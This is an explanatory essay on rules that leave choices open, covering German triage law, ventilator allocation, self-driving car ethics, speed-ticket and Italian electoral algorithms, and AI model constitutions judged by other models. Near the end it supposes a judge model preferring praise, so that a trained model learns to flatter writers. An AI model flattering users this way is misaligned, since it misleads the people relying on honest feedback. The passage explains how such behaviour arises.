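In Germany, elected officials did decide, but only after a court told them to. In March 2020 the country had no law on pandemic triage, so medical societies wrote a guideline. Knochel, Schmolke and colleagues explain in *Translating theories of justice into a practice model for triage* (2023) that the guideline ranked patients by their likelihood of surviving to hospital discharge, regardless of how long they might live afterwards. It ruled out age limits and let disability count only where it significantly affected prognosis.

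The guideline had to comply with a constitution that forbids weighing the worth of one human life against another. For that reason, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that the authorities may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save a larger number of people on the ground. The guideline combined two ideas of justice by giving every patient an equal right to an individual assessment and using the results to determine who got treatment.

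Several people with severe disabilities complained to the court that a guideline from medical societies did not protect them. On 16 December 2021 the court agreed that the legislature had a duty to act, so that nobody would be disadvantaged because of a disability when intensive care ran short. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarizes its main rules:

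- Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival.
- They could not consider disability, age or frailty.
- Two experienced doctors generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- Doctors could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another, a practice known as ex-post triage.

The statute thus adopted one reading, short-term survival, but barred doctors from using age even to predict it. The ban on ex-post triage further limited saving the most lives. Suppose a patient on a ventilator has worsened until his chance of survival is 10%, and a new patient arrives with a chance of 80%. The 2020 guideline let doctors compare the two because it covered patients already receiving treatment as well as new ones. Under the statute, the first patient kept the ventilator as long as treatment was still medically justified. Knochel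 and colleagues expected the ban to lead to more deaths. Its supporters could answer that the first patient is not a means of saving the second, and that without the ban nobody in intensive care could be sure of keeping a bed.

Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void in a decision of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November. The official wording in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) cites the freedom to practise an occupation, which only a valid law can restrict. The court held that the federal parliament had no power to pass this law, because the constitution leaves the matter to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether the ban on ex-post triage, or any of the other rules, was acceptable in substance.

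A comment on Verfassungsblog (2025) complained that the court had found "the legislature" in breach of its duty, then told it four years later that it was not the legislature responsible. But the Bremen doctors' chamber welcomed the ruling in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). Two emergency and intensive-care doctors from Bremerhaven were among those who had brought the case.

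Under the ruling, section 5c counts as never having been in force, so German doctors are roughly where they were before 2022, with professional recommendations but no triage statute. The legislature still has a duty to protect disabled people. In June 2026, according to Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the state health ministers agreed that a law must protect disabled people from discrimination and give doctors legal certainty. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass such a law themselves or need a federal one, and asked for suggested wording.

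The German Disability Council's April 2026 position paper, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, accepts current and short-term probability of survival as the only permissible criterion, which is nearly the wording of the old statute. But the council treats the criterion as a threshold. Once doctors have found that several patients have a real prospect of surviving intensive care, the council does not want them to compare those patients' chances. The medical societies' guideline used the chance of survival to minimize deaths, which requires that comparison. If one patient has an 80% chance and another 40%, the guideline favours the first, while the council regards them as equals and does not say how to choose between them. A state parliament could copy the agreed phrase into a new law without resolving this disagreement,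 which doctors would then discover in the next pandemic.

### Savulescu's algorithm and the case against maximizing

Savulescu thinks policymakers should write such choices as a decision tree, so that anyone who disagrees can see which step to change. Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson designed one for ventilators. In its compulsory first step, doctors consider how much a ventilator would raise each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. If there are still too few ventilators, a society can add steps that reflect its values, such as a lottery, priority for the young, compensation for historical injustice, or a count of life-years adjusted for quality of life.

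The first step differs from the American rule of treating those most likely to survive. A patient with a 90% chance of surviving on a ventilator and a 50% chance without one gains 40 percentage points. A patient with a 60% chance on a ventilator and none without it gains 60, so the second patient should get priority. How long each patient needs the ventilator also matters. If Walter would need it for two weeks and Nadia for one, giving it to Walter would save 0.8 people on average over two weeks, while giving it to Nadia and then to someone like her would save 1.2. Even a doctor who only counts patients discharged alive might therefore prefer Nadia.

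Savulescu made this step compulsory because saving the greatest number has support from the public and from more than one moral theory. In one survey, 107 of 109 people would rescue five people from a lifeboat rather than one from another, and two would toss a coin. Self-interest also favours rescuing the five if you don't know which of the six you would be, because you would have a five in six chance of living, compared with one in two if a coin decided.

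The philosopher John Taurek defended tossing a coin because it treats all six people equally. Harris's view also implies a coin toss. For Harris, a life matters because the person living it values it, and someone with a 20% chance of survival may want to live as much as someone with an 80% chance. A hospital that always maximizes survival would never give the ventilator to the first person when the two compete for it. Savulescu replies that treating everyone equally would use scarce ventilators on people who are very unlikely to survive. The public seems to agree up to a point, but people in the surveys often chose a coin toss when two patients' chances were nearly the same, such as 49% and 51%.

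Relying on public opinion is a problem because the same surveys found that people preferred to save patients without disabilities, the kind of preference the German court ordered the legislature to guard against. Harris thinks it is outrageous to let preferences decide who lives. Savulescu agrees that preferences need support from moral argument. He thinks that people who are blind, deaf or paralysed have a strong case for equal consideration, but that permanent unconsciousness should clearly count against a patient. Many disabilities fall in what he calls a grey zone, and the decision tree doesn't settle those cases.

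The tree does make it easier to see where people disagree. Harris and the German Disability Council would both object to the first step, because it compares patients' chances. Someone who wants to count life-years could accept that step and argue only about what comes next. But the tree does not define "survival" in the first step, which could mean leaving hospital or living another five years, and Savulescu accepts that people will keep debating how to interpret each step.

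## Self-driving cars, crash priorities and careful driving

A self-driving car that is about to crash has a fraction of a second to act, so its programmers have to decide beforehand what it should do. Hardly anyone objects to a car that drives carefully and hurts as few people as possible. Psychologists have asked millions of people what such a car should do in a crash, and British officials have spent years trying to define careful driving for ordinary journeys.

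### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans recruited through a website that pays people for small tasks. In a typical scenario, a car could stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger.

Of the 182 people in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. People in the third survey still leaned towards the sacrifice when they imagined a relative in the car with them.

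They were much less keen to buy such a car. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and their relative. In the sixth survey, the median was 59 if the government did not regulate the software and 21 if it required cars to minimize casualties.

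Most respondents understood "save the most lives" the same way and wanted other people's cars to follow it, but each had a reason to want an exception for their own, much as someone can support a tax and hope to avoid paying it. Clearer wording would not help, because the conflict doesn't come from a hidden disagreement about what the rule requires.

Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimize casualties could lead to more deaths by putting off buyers. Suppose the cars would prevent 500 deaths a year, and the law would prevent five more. If the law put off enough buyers to delay the cars by a year, it would take a century to make up for the loss. But what people said in 2015 about buying a car that didn't exist is weak evidence of what they would do, and people who hail a robotaxi don't choose its software.

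### The Moral Machine and its missing option

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put such choices to far more people. Its website showed visitors a car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and asked which outcome they preferred. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

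Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, so they spared the young about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high social status.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern consists mainly of Latin America and places with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. People in Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Most of these differences are in strength rather than direction, but strength matters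 when preferences conflict. Two cars tuned to different clusters might both save a child over one old man but disagree if there were two old men.

The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. The website also didn't let them answer that a feature should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added that option. They randomly split 2,352 people in the US and UK into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse, and 87.7% chose to save the women. The other group could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

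Someone who thinks sex is irrelevant still has to choose whom to save in a forced choice, and a slight inclination towards saving women may decide the answer. Millions of such answers add up to what looks like a ranking of lives. An engineer who turned that ranking into weights would build a car that almost everyone in the second group would reject. Bigman and Gray point out that a forced choice between Black and white victims might reveal racial bias, but would not show that people want racist cars.

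In a reply published with their paper, the Moral Machine team objected that "treat equally" sounds attractive partly because it doesn't mention killing. They argued that it would be equally accurate to describe a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each feature after finishing their dilemmas. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment, but for age it favoured the young. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, although over 99% of these visitors moved at least one.

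The two teams disagree about age, but they largely agree that people don't want sex, fitness or status to count, even though the original dilemmas suggested otherwise.

### What equal treatment would require

"Treat them equally" has several readings too. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people who choose this answer want the car to ignore personal characteristics. A programmer would then know what to leave out, but not what the car should do, since every rule in the table ignores age and sex.

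| Rule | A woman ahead, a man to the side | Three people ahead, one to the side | A mother and child ahead; swerving left kills only the child, swerving right only the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | The woman dies | Three die | Both die |
| Choose at random | Either may die, with equal chances | One or three die, with equal chances | The child, the mother or both die, with equal chances |
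| Save the most lives | No answer | One dies | One dies, but the rule doesn't determine which |

A programmer could combine rules, for example by having the car choose at random among the options that save the most lives. In the last case, the car would then never kill both.

Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people to choose between saving one victim, saving the other, and following a specific impartial rule. People chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice, and 61% when it meant alternating between the two kinds of victim.

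Support also depended on who the victims were. It was 90% when they were a man and a woman, 74% for a doctor and a homeless person, and only 41% for a child and an elderly person. In Bigman and Gray's first survey, 77% wanted cars to treat young and old equally. In their second, 61% chose equal treatment when the option was worded as deciding "who to save and who to kill" without considering age. The samples differ and the latest is small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But one would expect this pattern if some people had agreed to equal treatment without picturing the child's death.

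### The German rules and the Mercedes episode

In October 2016 the magazine *Car and Driver* quoted Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, as saying that a car sure of saving only one person should "save the one in the car". This led to headlines that Mercedes would put its customers before pedestrians. Its parent company, Daimler, replied that the magazine had misquoted him, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. In the interview, von Hugo had argued that a car can predict what will happen to its passengers better than what will happen to people outside. A rule to save whoever the car is surest of saving sounds more impartial than a rule to save the customer, but a car would usually do the same thing under either rule.

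A German government ethics commission proposed rules for such cases the following year. It put human life above animal life and prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. It also rejected offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. In 2021 parliament wrote the ban on weighing personal features into the Road Traffic Act. The act requires systems that avoid and reduce harm, but does not specify whether a car may kill one person to save three.

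Awad and colleagues point out that the ban on considering age clashes with the preference they found for sparing children, and they expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that most people would support the ban, at least until they saw it applied. A German court would probably give neither survey much weight, because the country's constitution, which forbids the state to shoot down a hijacked airliner, does not make the worth of a life depend on public opinion.

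### How ordinary driving spreads risk

A common objection is that these dilemmas are too rare to matter. They require a car that can't stop but can predict exactly who will die on each path, and a car with such good information could usually have braked earlier. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even unlikely events will happen once millions of these cars are on the road, and that the software needs some rule for them anyway. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how often human drivers face such choices, since those who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them. These replies show that someone has to choose a rule, but not that the choice deserves much attention, since a simple rule like "brake hard and stay in lane" might be enough.

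A stronger reply is that cars also distribute risk when a crash is only possible. Awad and colleagues mention this briefly, but it applies to every journey. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The figures below are invented.

| Position in the gap | Passenger deaths per billion overtakes | Cyclist deaths per billion overtakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 9 |
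| In the middle | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Close to the lorry | 5 | 2 | 7 |

A designer who wants the fewest deaths would program the car to keep to the middle. One who puts passengers first would have it pass closer to the cyclist, and one who thinks that people in cars should bear the danger that cars create would have it pass closer to the lorry. The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which is safer for both but takes longer and may tempt the driver behind to do something more dangerous. Human drivers each make this choice separately, but a software update can change it for a whole fleet at once.

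The two kinds of choice differ somewhat, because a driver overtaking a cyclist doesn't pick out a victim. People also accept small risks from traffic, though they would never accept a deliberate sacrifice. These differences matter a great deal to someone who objects to choosing who dies, but much less to someone who judges by the number of deaths. Small risks repeated a billion times probably kill more people than brake failures in front of two groups of pedestrians.

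### "Careful and competent"

Regulators have to decide how much of this everyday risk to allow. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a self-driving car only if it can travel "safely and legally". The minister must also publish principles for judging safety. Those principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer than they would be without such cars.

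The Law Commissions, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, had earlier consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whose overall safety record the cars would have to better. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, reports that everyone who responded agreed the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. The Commissions recommended that the minister set the standard. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% didn't. Some of the opponents thought it was less strict than the government intended.

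Researchers working for the Department for Transport then held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk. The department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that some participants thought "careful and competent" should mean the top 5% of drivers, while another thought it described half of them. The share who called it a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Participants became more favourable once they understood it as a higher standard than the average driver's. A graph shown in the workshops had presented it as the "golden standard".

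The rise in support therefore depended partly on the organisers' interpretation. Their report recommends defining the benchmark as the standard of the very best drivers. The draft principles, published that June, set a lower standard by comparing cars with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules. For example, if drivers who fit that description had 15 injury crashes per 100 million miles and the top 5% of all drivers had 5, a car with 10 would easily meet the draft standard but fail the one that some participants may have thought they were endorsing.

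The Act allows a standard higher than "careful and competent", but the draft sets an equivalent one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths and injuries. The department answers that nobody has defined a higher standard, that a planned United Nations regulation uses the same one, and that a stricter test would delay cars that could save lives. The argument about delay is sound only if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace.

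Officials also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for lack of data. Fatal crashes are rare enough that this is a real problem. If careful drivers had one every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without one before officials could be 95% confident that it was no worse. Less serious crashes are more common, so testing a target for those would take far fewer miles. The department cites a study by the robotaxi company Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles in the US and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers.

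The department chose instead to test behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and keeping control of the car. It reasons that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as them. Workshop participants also described good driving in terms of behaviour. But a car could pass every behavioural test and still crash more often than a careful driver because it makes errors no human would. The Act also sets a "level of safety", which sounds more like a standard for results than for behaviour.

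Many respondents to the call for evidence also wanted every group of road users to become safer, and 85% of the 59 who answered a question about a principle of equality and fairness supported it. Under the draft, self-driving cars should improve road safety "for all", but the draft explains this as avoiding any "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. Suppose self-driving cars cut annual deaths among car occupants from 100 to 40 while deaths among pedestrians rose from 50 to 52. Roads would be safer overall, but not for all. People could disagree about whether two extra deaths were disproportionate, and both sides could cite the draft. This trade-off may not arise, since Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

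The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the final principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

### How strictly a car should follow the rules

Under the Act, a self-driving car drives "legally" if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. Lawmakers evidently expected these cars to break the rules occasionally. But a single infraction gives the minister grounds to suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation, so the minister will have to decide which infractions to overlook.

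Companies have run into trouble both by programming cars to obey traffic law and by letting them break it as ordinary drivers do. In 2009 one of Google's early self-driving cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely and they kept edging forward. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the US because its experimental driving software let them roll slowly through some stop signs, as many people do.

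The British draft requires cars to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official guide to using the road, and to behave in ways that other road users understand. A car can usually do both, but Google's could not. In the Norfolk workshops, drivers and non-drivers disagreed about how a careful and competent car would behave. Non-drivers wanted self-driving cars to follow the Code without deviation, except perhaps to avoid an accident. Drivers wanted the cars to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and some feared that rigid obedience would frustrate other people into driving dangerously.

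Even if self-driving cars were required to obey traffic rules strictly, a programmer would still have to decide what each rule means. When researchers asked programmers to encode an ordinary speed limit, the resulting programs counted widely different numbers of violations for the same driver.

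## Laws turned into computer programs

A speed limit looks like the easiest kind of law to automate, since a car is either above the limit or not. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in a 2013 paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits on the route, and asked each to write a program that would issue tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to do it.

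The researchers asked one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent. They gave a third group a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) write in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that one ticket per reading could mean over 500 tickets for the one-hour trip, on a route with at most two police cars on any day and often none.

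Each programmer had to decide what counts as one offence and how far above the limit a driver may go. Suppose a car on a road with a 30 mph limit has these recorded speeds, in mph, at one-second intervals: 31, 32, 29, 31, 36, 37, 36 and 30.

| | No tolerance | 5 mph tolerance | 10 mph tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket per reading | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| One ticket per episode | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Even "episode" needs a definition. The single reading of 29 splits this driver's speeding into two episodes, but a program that required ten seconds below the limit between episodes would count only one. And if each reading is an offence, a sensor that takes two readings a second instead of one will roughly double the fines for the same driving.

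Tolerance matters partly because drivers can't hold an exact speed. In the experiment, the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

### What a speed limit is for

The law seems to have simply omitted whether to count speeding offences by reading or by episode. Lawmakers pictured an officer measuring a passing car once, so they had no reason to consider how to count hundreds of measurements. Most people would probably treat one stretch of speeding as one offence, though they might want a longer stretch to carry a larger penalty.

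How much speeding to tolerate is harder to settle. Most police officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider writing a ticket, according to Ars Technica, and whether a program should do the same depends on what the tickets are for. Someone who wants tickets to prevent crashes might fine a driver for doing 36 mph past a school when classes let out, but not on the same road at dawn. Someone who thinks rules should bind everyone equally would fine the driver both times, and so might a town that needs the money.

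Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote such laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be lenient and patchy. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren gives the example of a motorway in suburban Maryland with a limit of 55 mph, where anyone driving at the limit would risk being hit from behind. Van Doren suggests calling strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". The strict rule satisfies the activists who wanted it, and drivers can tolerate it as long as the police rarely apply it.

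This resembles the agreements on wording that Sunstein describes, and a program would disrupt it. If the program fines everyone above 55, drivers lose the leniency they were counting on. If it allows 10 mph over the limit and the code is public, the activists lose because the limit is in effect 65.

Leniency also has drawbacks. *Speeding into the Future* reports that in 2013 cameras in Washington, D.C. issued over 580,000 speeding tickets, while police officers issued roughly 80,000. It also cites a study of Montgomery County, Maryland, which found that drivers were 62% less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph on roads with cameras. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias in deciding whom to punish, but they point out that a program can't excuse someone rushing a patient to hospital unless its designers anticipated that case. They propose that a government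 which automates one stage of enforcement should keep people in another, for example to review the tickets or hear appeals.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the student programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), and she would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. This is weaker evidence of a dispute than it seems, because some of the students had written strict programs only after the researchers told them to apply the letter of the law. Others may have thought their program was right but not wanted it to catch them, much as people in Bonnefon's surveys wanted other people's cars to save the most lives.

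### One clause and three ways to count

In *Algorithmic Thinking for the Legal Writing*, Crafa (2024) found a gap in Italy's electoral law that is harder to trace to disagreement about the law's purpose.

Of the 400 members of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, 245 win their seats by proportional representation in 27 constituencies. Officials first work out how many of these seats each party or coalition should get nationally, then decide which constituencies those seats will come from. In 2022, for example, the Five Star Movement was due 41 seats nationally.

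To do this, they divide the votes in each constituency by its number of seats. In Sardinia, 623,528 votes and 7 seats gave 89,075 votes per seat. The Five Star Movement had enough votes for 1.68 seats, so it got one seat immediately and competed for a leftover seat with its remaining fraction of 0.68. Leftover seats go to the parties with the largest fractions, but the law excludes any party that has already received its national total.

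The word "already" is clear enough, but it refers to a sequence of steps that the law doesn't specify. Suppose two constituencies each have one leftover seat, and parties P and Q are each due one more seat nationally.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| P's fraction | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Q's fraction | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If officials start in the North, P wins the seat there and reaches its total, so Q gets the South. If they start in the South, P wins there and Q gets the North. Each party gets the same number of seats either way, but different candidates enter parliament.

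Crafa found three procedures that fit the text.

- Algorithm A finishes one constituency completely, including its leftover seats, before starting the next.
- Algorithm B first hands out the whole-number seats in every constituency. It then goes through the constituencies again to hand out the leftover seats, excluding each party as soon as it reaches its total.
- Algorithm C also starts with the whole-number seats everywhere, then checks once which parties have reached their totals. It gives the leftover seats to the remaining parties with the largest fractions, even if that takes some of them over their totals. Finally, it corrects the excess by taking back the seats that those parties won with their smallest fractions.

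In the example, Algorithm C gives both seats to P, then moves the South seat to Q because 0.6 is P's smaller fraction. The result is the same wherever officials start.

Italian officials seem to use Algorithm C. Crafa inferred this from parliamentary documents, because the manual for the people who do the count is not public. Crafa thinks C is not the most natural reading of the text.

### The 2022 election under each reading

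Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, ran all three algorithms on the votes from the September 2022 general election. With Algorithm C, the program assigned 389 of the 391 seats it covered to the same people as the official count. The other two are among four seats that the Chamber's Committee on Elections began investigating in July 2025. The program therefore closely reproduces the official procedure, and changing only the algorithm isolates the effect of the missing order of steps.

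When the program took the constituencies in the order of the official worksheets, A and C disagreed about eight people, with four elected only under A and four only under C. Sardinia, the second-to-last constituency, shows how this happens. Under C, its final leftover seat goes to the Five Star Movement, which has a fraction of 0.68. Under A, the party already has 43 seats, two more than its total, because the exclusion clause doesn't limit whole-number seats. The party with the next largest fraction has also reached its total, so the seat goes to the centre-left coalition, whose fraction of 0.006 is the smallest in the election.

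That seat brings the centre-left to its full total, so it can't receive any of the leftover seats in the last constituency, Trentino-Alto Adige. There it loses a seat that it would have won with a fraction of 0.86, and the centre-right gets one with a fraction of 0.01. As a result, Diego Binelli enters parliament instead of Sara Ferrari. Umberto Bossi, the founder of the Lega party, also loses his seat under A.

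Reversing the order of the constituencies under A replaces six deputies with six others. Coppola then tried 1,000 random orders and got 560 different outcomes. Roberto Rampi, a candidate who lost in 2022, would have won a seat in 707 of them. In 29% of the 1,000 orders, A left one or two seats that no rule in the law could fill. These figures measure how much the text leaves open, not anyone's real chances of election, since officials would presumably follow some conventional order.

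Algorithm B left two seats unfilled even when it took the constituencies in the worksheets' order. A 1993 law prescribed much the same procedure, except that it fixed the order of the constituencies, and seats went unassigned in 1994, 1996 and 2001. Officials filled them by a method that the law in force in 2022 doesn't prescribe for this step.

Coppola calls all three readings admissible as descriptions of a computation, not as law, and a court might well accept only C. Lawyers have methods for choosing between readings of a text, which researchers have also tried on the written rules for AI models. They could argue that B makes the law's correction step pointless, because under B no party ever exceeds its total, and that an election result shouldn't depend on which region officials count first. If those arguments succeed, the clause's accepted purposes settle what its wording leaves open,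 so it isn't an underdetermined norm. But a programmer has to notice the ambiguity before considering those purposes. One who worked through the constituencies from first to last would produce Algorithm A, and the program would run without an error message.

### Telling an oversight from a hidden dispute

The gap in the Italian law was probably an oversight, although Renato Borruso, a former judge whom Crafa cites, thought that legislators often write evasively because they need a compromise. Parties bargain mainly over how many seats they will get, and A and C give every party the same number when officials use the worksheets' order. A moves a seat between parties in about 9% of the random orders, but legislators could hardly have planned for that. An earlier electoral law had a similar flaw in the way it allocated seats within constituencies, which Pennisi described in *The Italian Bug*.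 That law had inherited the flaw from its predecessor, and the debate over reform had overlooked it.

An oversight can still turn into a dispute. Before an election, all parties could probably agree on Algorithm C quickly, because none of them would know which candidates it would help. After the votes were counted, Ferrari would have a reason to defend C, and Binelli would have a reason to defend A.

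In a similar case from another part of the 2022 count, Coppola reports that the official minutes for Tuscany give two sets of percentages for the lists of one party, Brothers of Italy. Irene Gori would be elected under one set and Francesco Michelotti under the other. Officials declared Michelotti elected, Gori appealed, and almost three years after the vote the Committee on Elections opened an investigation. Self-interest is enough to explain why the two candidates would prefer different percentages, whatever their views on representation.

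One way to tell the two kinds of gap apart is to show people the rival results before anyone knows who will benefit. If they quickly agree on which result they meant, the gap was an oversight, but if they argue, they probably disagreed already. People would probably agree quickly about the Italian clause and about whether to fine drivers per reading or per episode. They would not agree quickly about how much speeding to tolerate, since they already know how they drive and what they want from the police.

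### Writing the law as code

Such gaps are easiest to close before a law takes effect, and translating a draft into code is one way to find them. Coppola traces the idea back to Sergot and colleagues, who wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program and found that this exposed imprecise passages. Parliament had already passed that act, but drafters could do the same with a bill. More recently, Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for translating statutes into software. The OECD's Rules as Code programme encourages governments to publish an official machine-readable version of their rules, so that companies and agencies don't each have to interpret the text.

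Without an official version, whoever writes the software settles the open questions. At the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment, the moderator, Harry Surden, gave the example of TurboTax, a program that Americans use to file their taxes. According to Robohub, the program depends on many judgements about tax law, and the tax authority accepts these judgements more or less without question.

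Writing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a gap in the law. In New South Wales, the law on counting votes was unclear about which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won at the same stage. Coppola recounts that the certified software used a defective reading, which changed the result of a council election. A better check is to have several people write programs independently and run them on the same data, as the West Point students did. If the results differ, someone has made a choice that the text left open. For a procedure with many repeated steps, like the Italian count, a single programmer can also shuffle the steps and see whether the result changes.

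Crafa doesn't want parliaments to enact software, because software fixes one interpretation rigidly and few citizens can read it. Crafa would instead write procedures as ordered steps in ordinary language, and has drafted an amendment that describes Algorithm C this way. Legislators could write a speed limit this way too, and one step could explain when an offence begins and ends. But the step on tolerance would need a number, which they would have to defend in public, and many might prefer to leave it out. Hartzog and colleagues would have some sympathy, because they think keeping people involved in enforcement can avoid the need to set "principles of forgiveness in stone".

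## Written rules for AI models and the ways they are read

Crafa wants parliaments to write procedures in ordinary language instead of code. Companies that build AI models already write many of their rules that way. A model specification, also called a constitution, describes how an AI model should behave, and developers use it to train or judge the model. Another AI model usually applies the specification, because people would take too long to check so many responses. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares such models to judges, because both interpret general language and choose between possible courses of action.

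### From a principle to a trained model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. In the first phase, a model that follows almost any instruction answers a set of harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the original revises the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revised answers. In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of responses, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. The developers then train the new model to produce more responses like those picked.

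The judge has to interpret each principle, even if no one has specified how. Suppose the principle is "minimize harm" and a novelist asks whether her manuscript is ready for publishers. One response praises it, and the other says bluntly that it isn't ready. A judge that counts only physical harm has no basis for choosing between them. A judge that counts hurt feelings will pick the praise, while one that counts a year of rejection letters will pick the blunt reply. If the judge picks the praise in 70% of such pairs, the model will probably learn to flatter novelists, even though no one at the company decided that it should.

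### Five judges and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judge models disagree about the same rule. The study rephrased 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as requirements, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive". Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

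The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges answer yes and the rest answer no, then

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one (0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32), and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most about a rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, failing to reach consensus in 94% of conversations. The rule's average entropy was 0.81, which implies a three-to-two split in about half of the conversations. The judges also failed to reach consensus in 86% of conversations on a rule that responses must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

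Many of the splits among the five models were probably about whether the rule applied at all, so they don't show that the models had rival conceptions of equality. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe. One judge may fail the reply because it doesn't recognize a right to anything, while another passes it because it discriminates against nobody. The rephrasing probably made this worse. Anthropic's original rules told a model to choose the better of two responses, so two pasta recipes would tie, but the rephrased rule requires a verdict on each. Such splits are more like the missing order of steps in Italy's electoral law than a dispute over what equality requires.

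A second experiment fits this explanation. He and colleagues gave a single model 12 different instructions for reading rules, adapted from the principles lawyers use to interpret statutes. The equality rule was among the five whose verdicts changed least. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought showed the opposite pattern. The five models disagreed about them in only 24% and 21% of conversations, but both rules were among the four most disputed when one model switched between instructions. Someone looking for ambiguous rules would therefore get a different list from each test.

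### Telling the judges how to read

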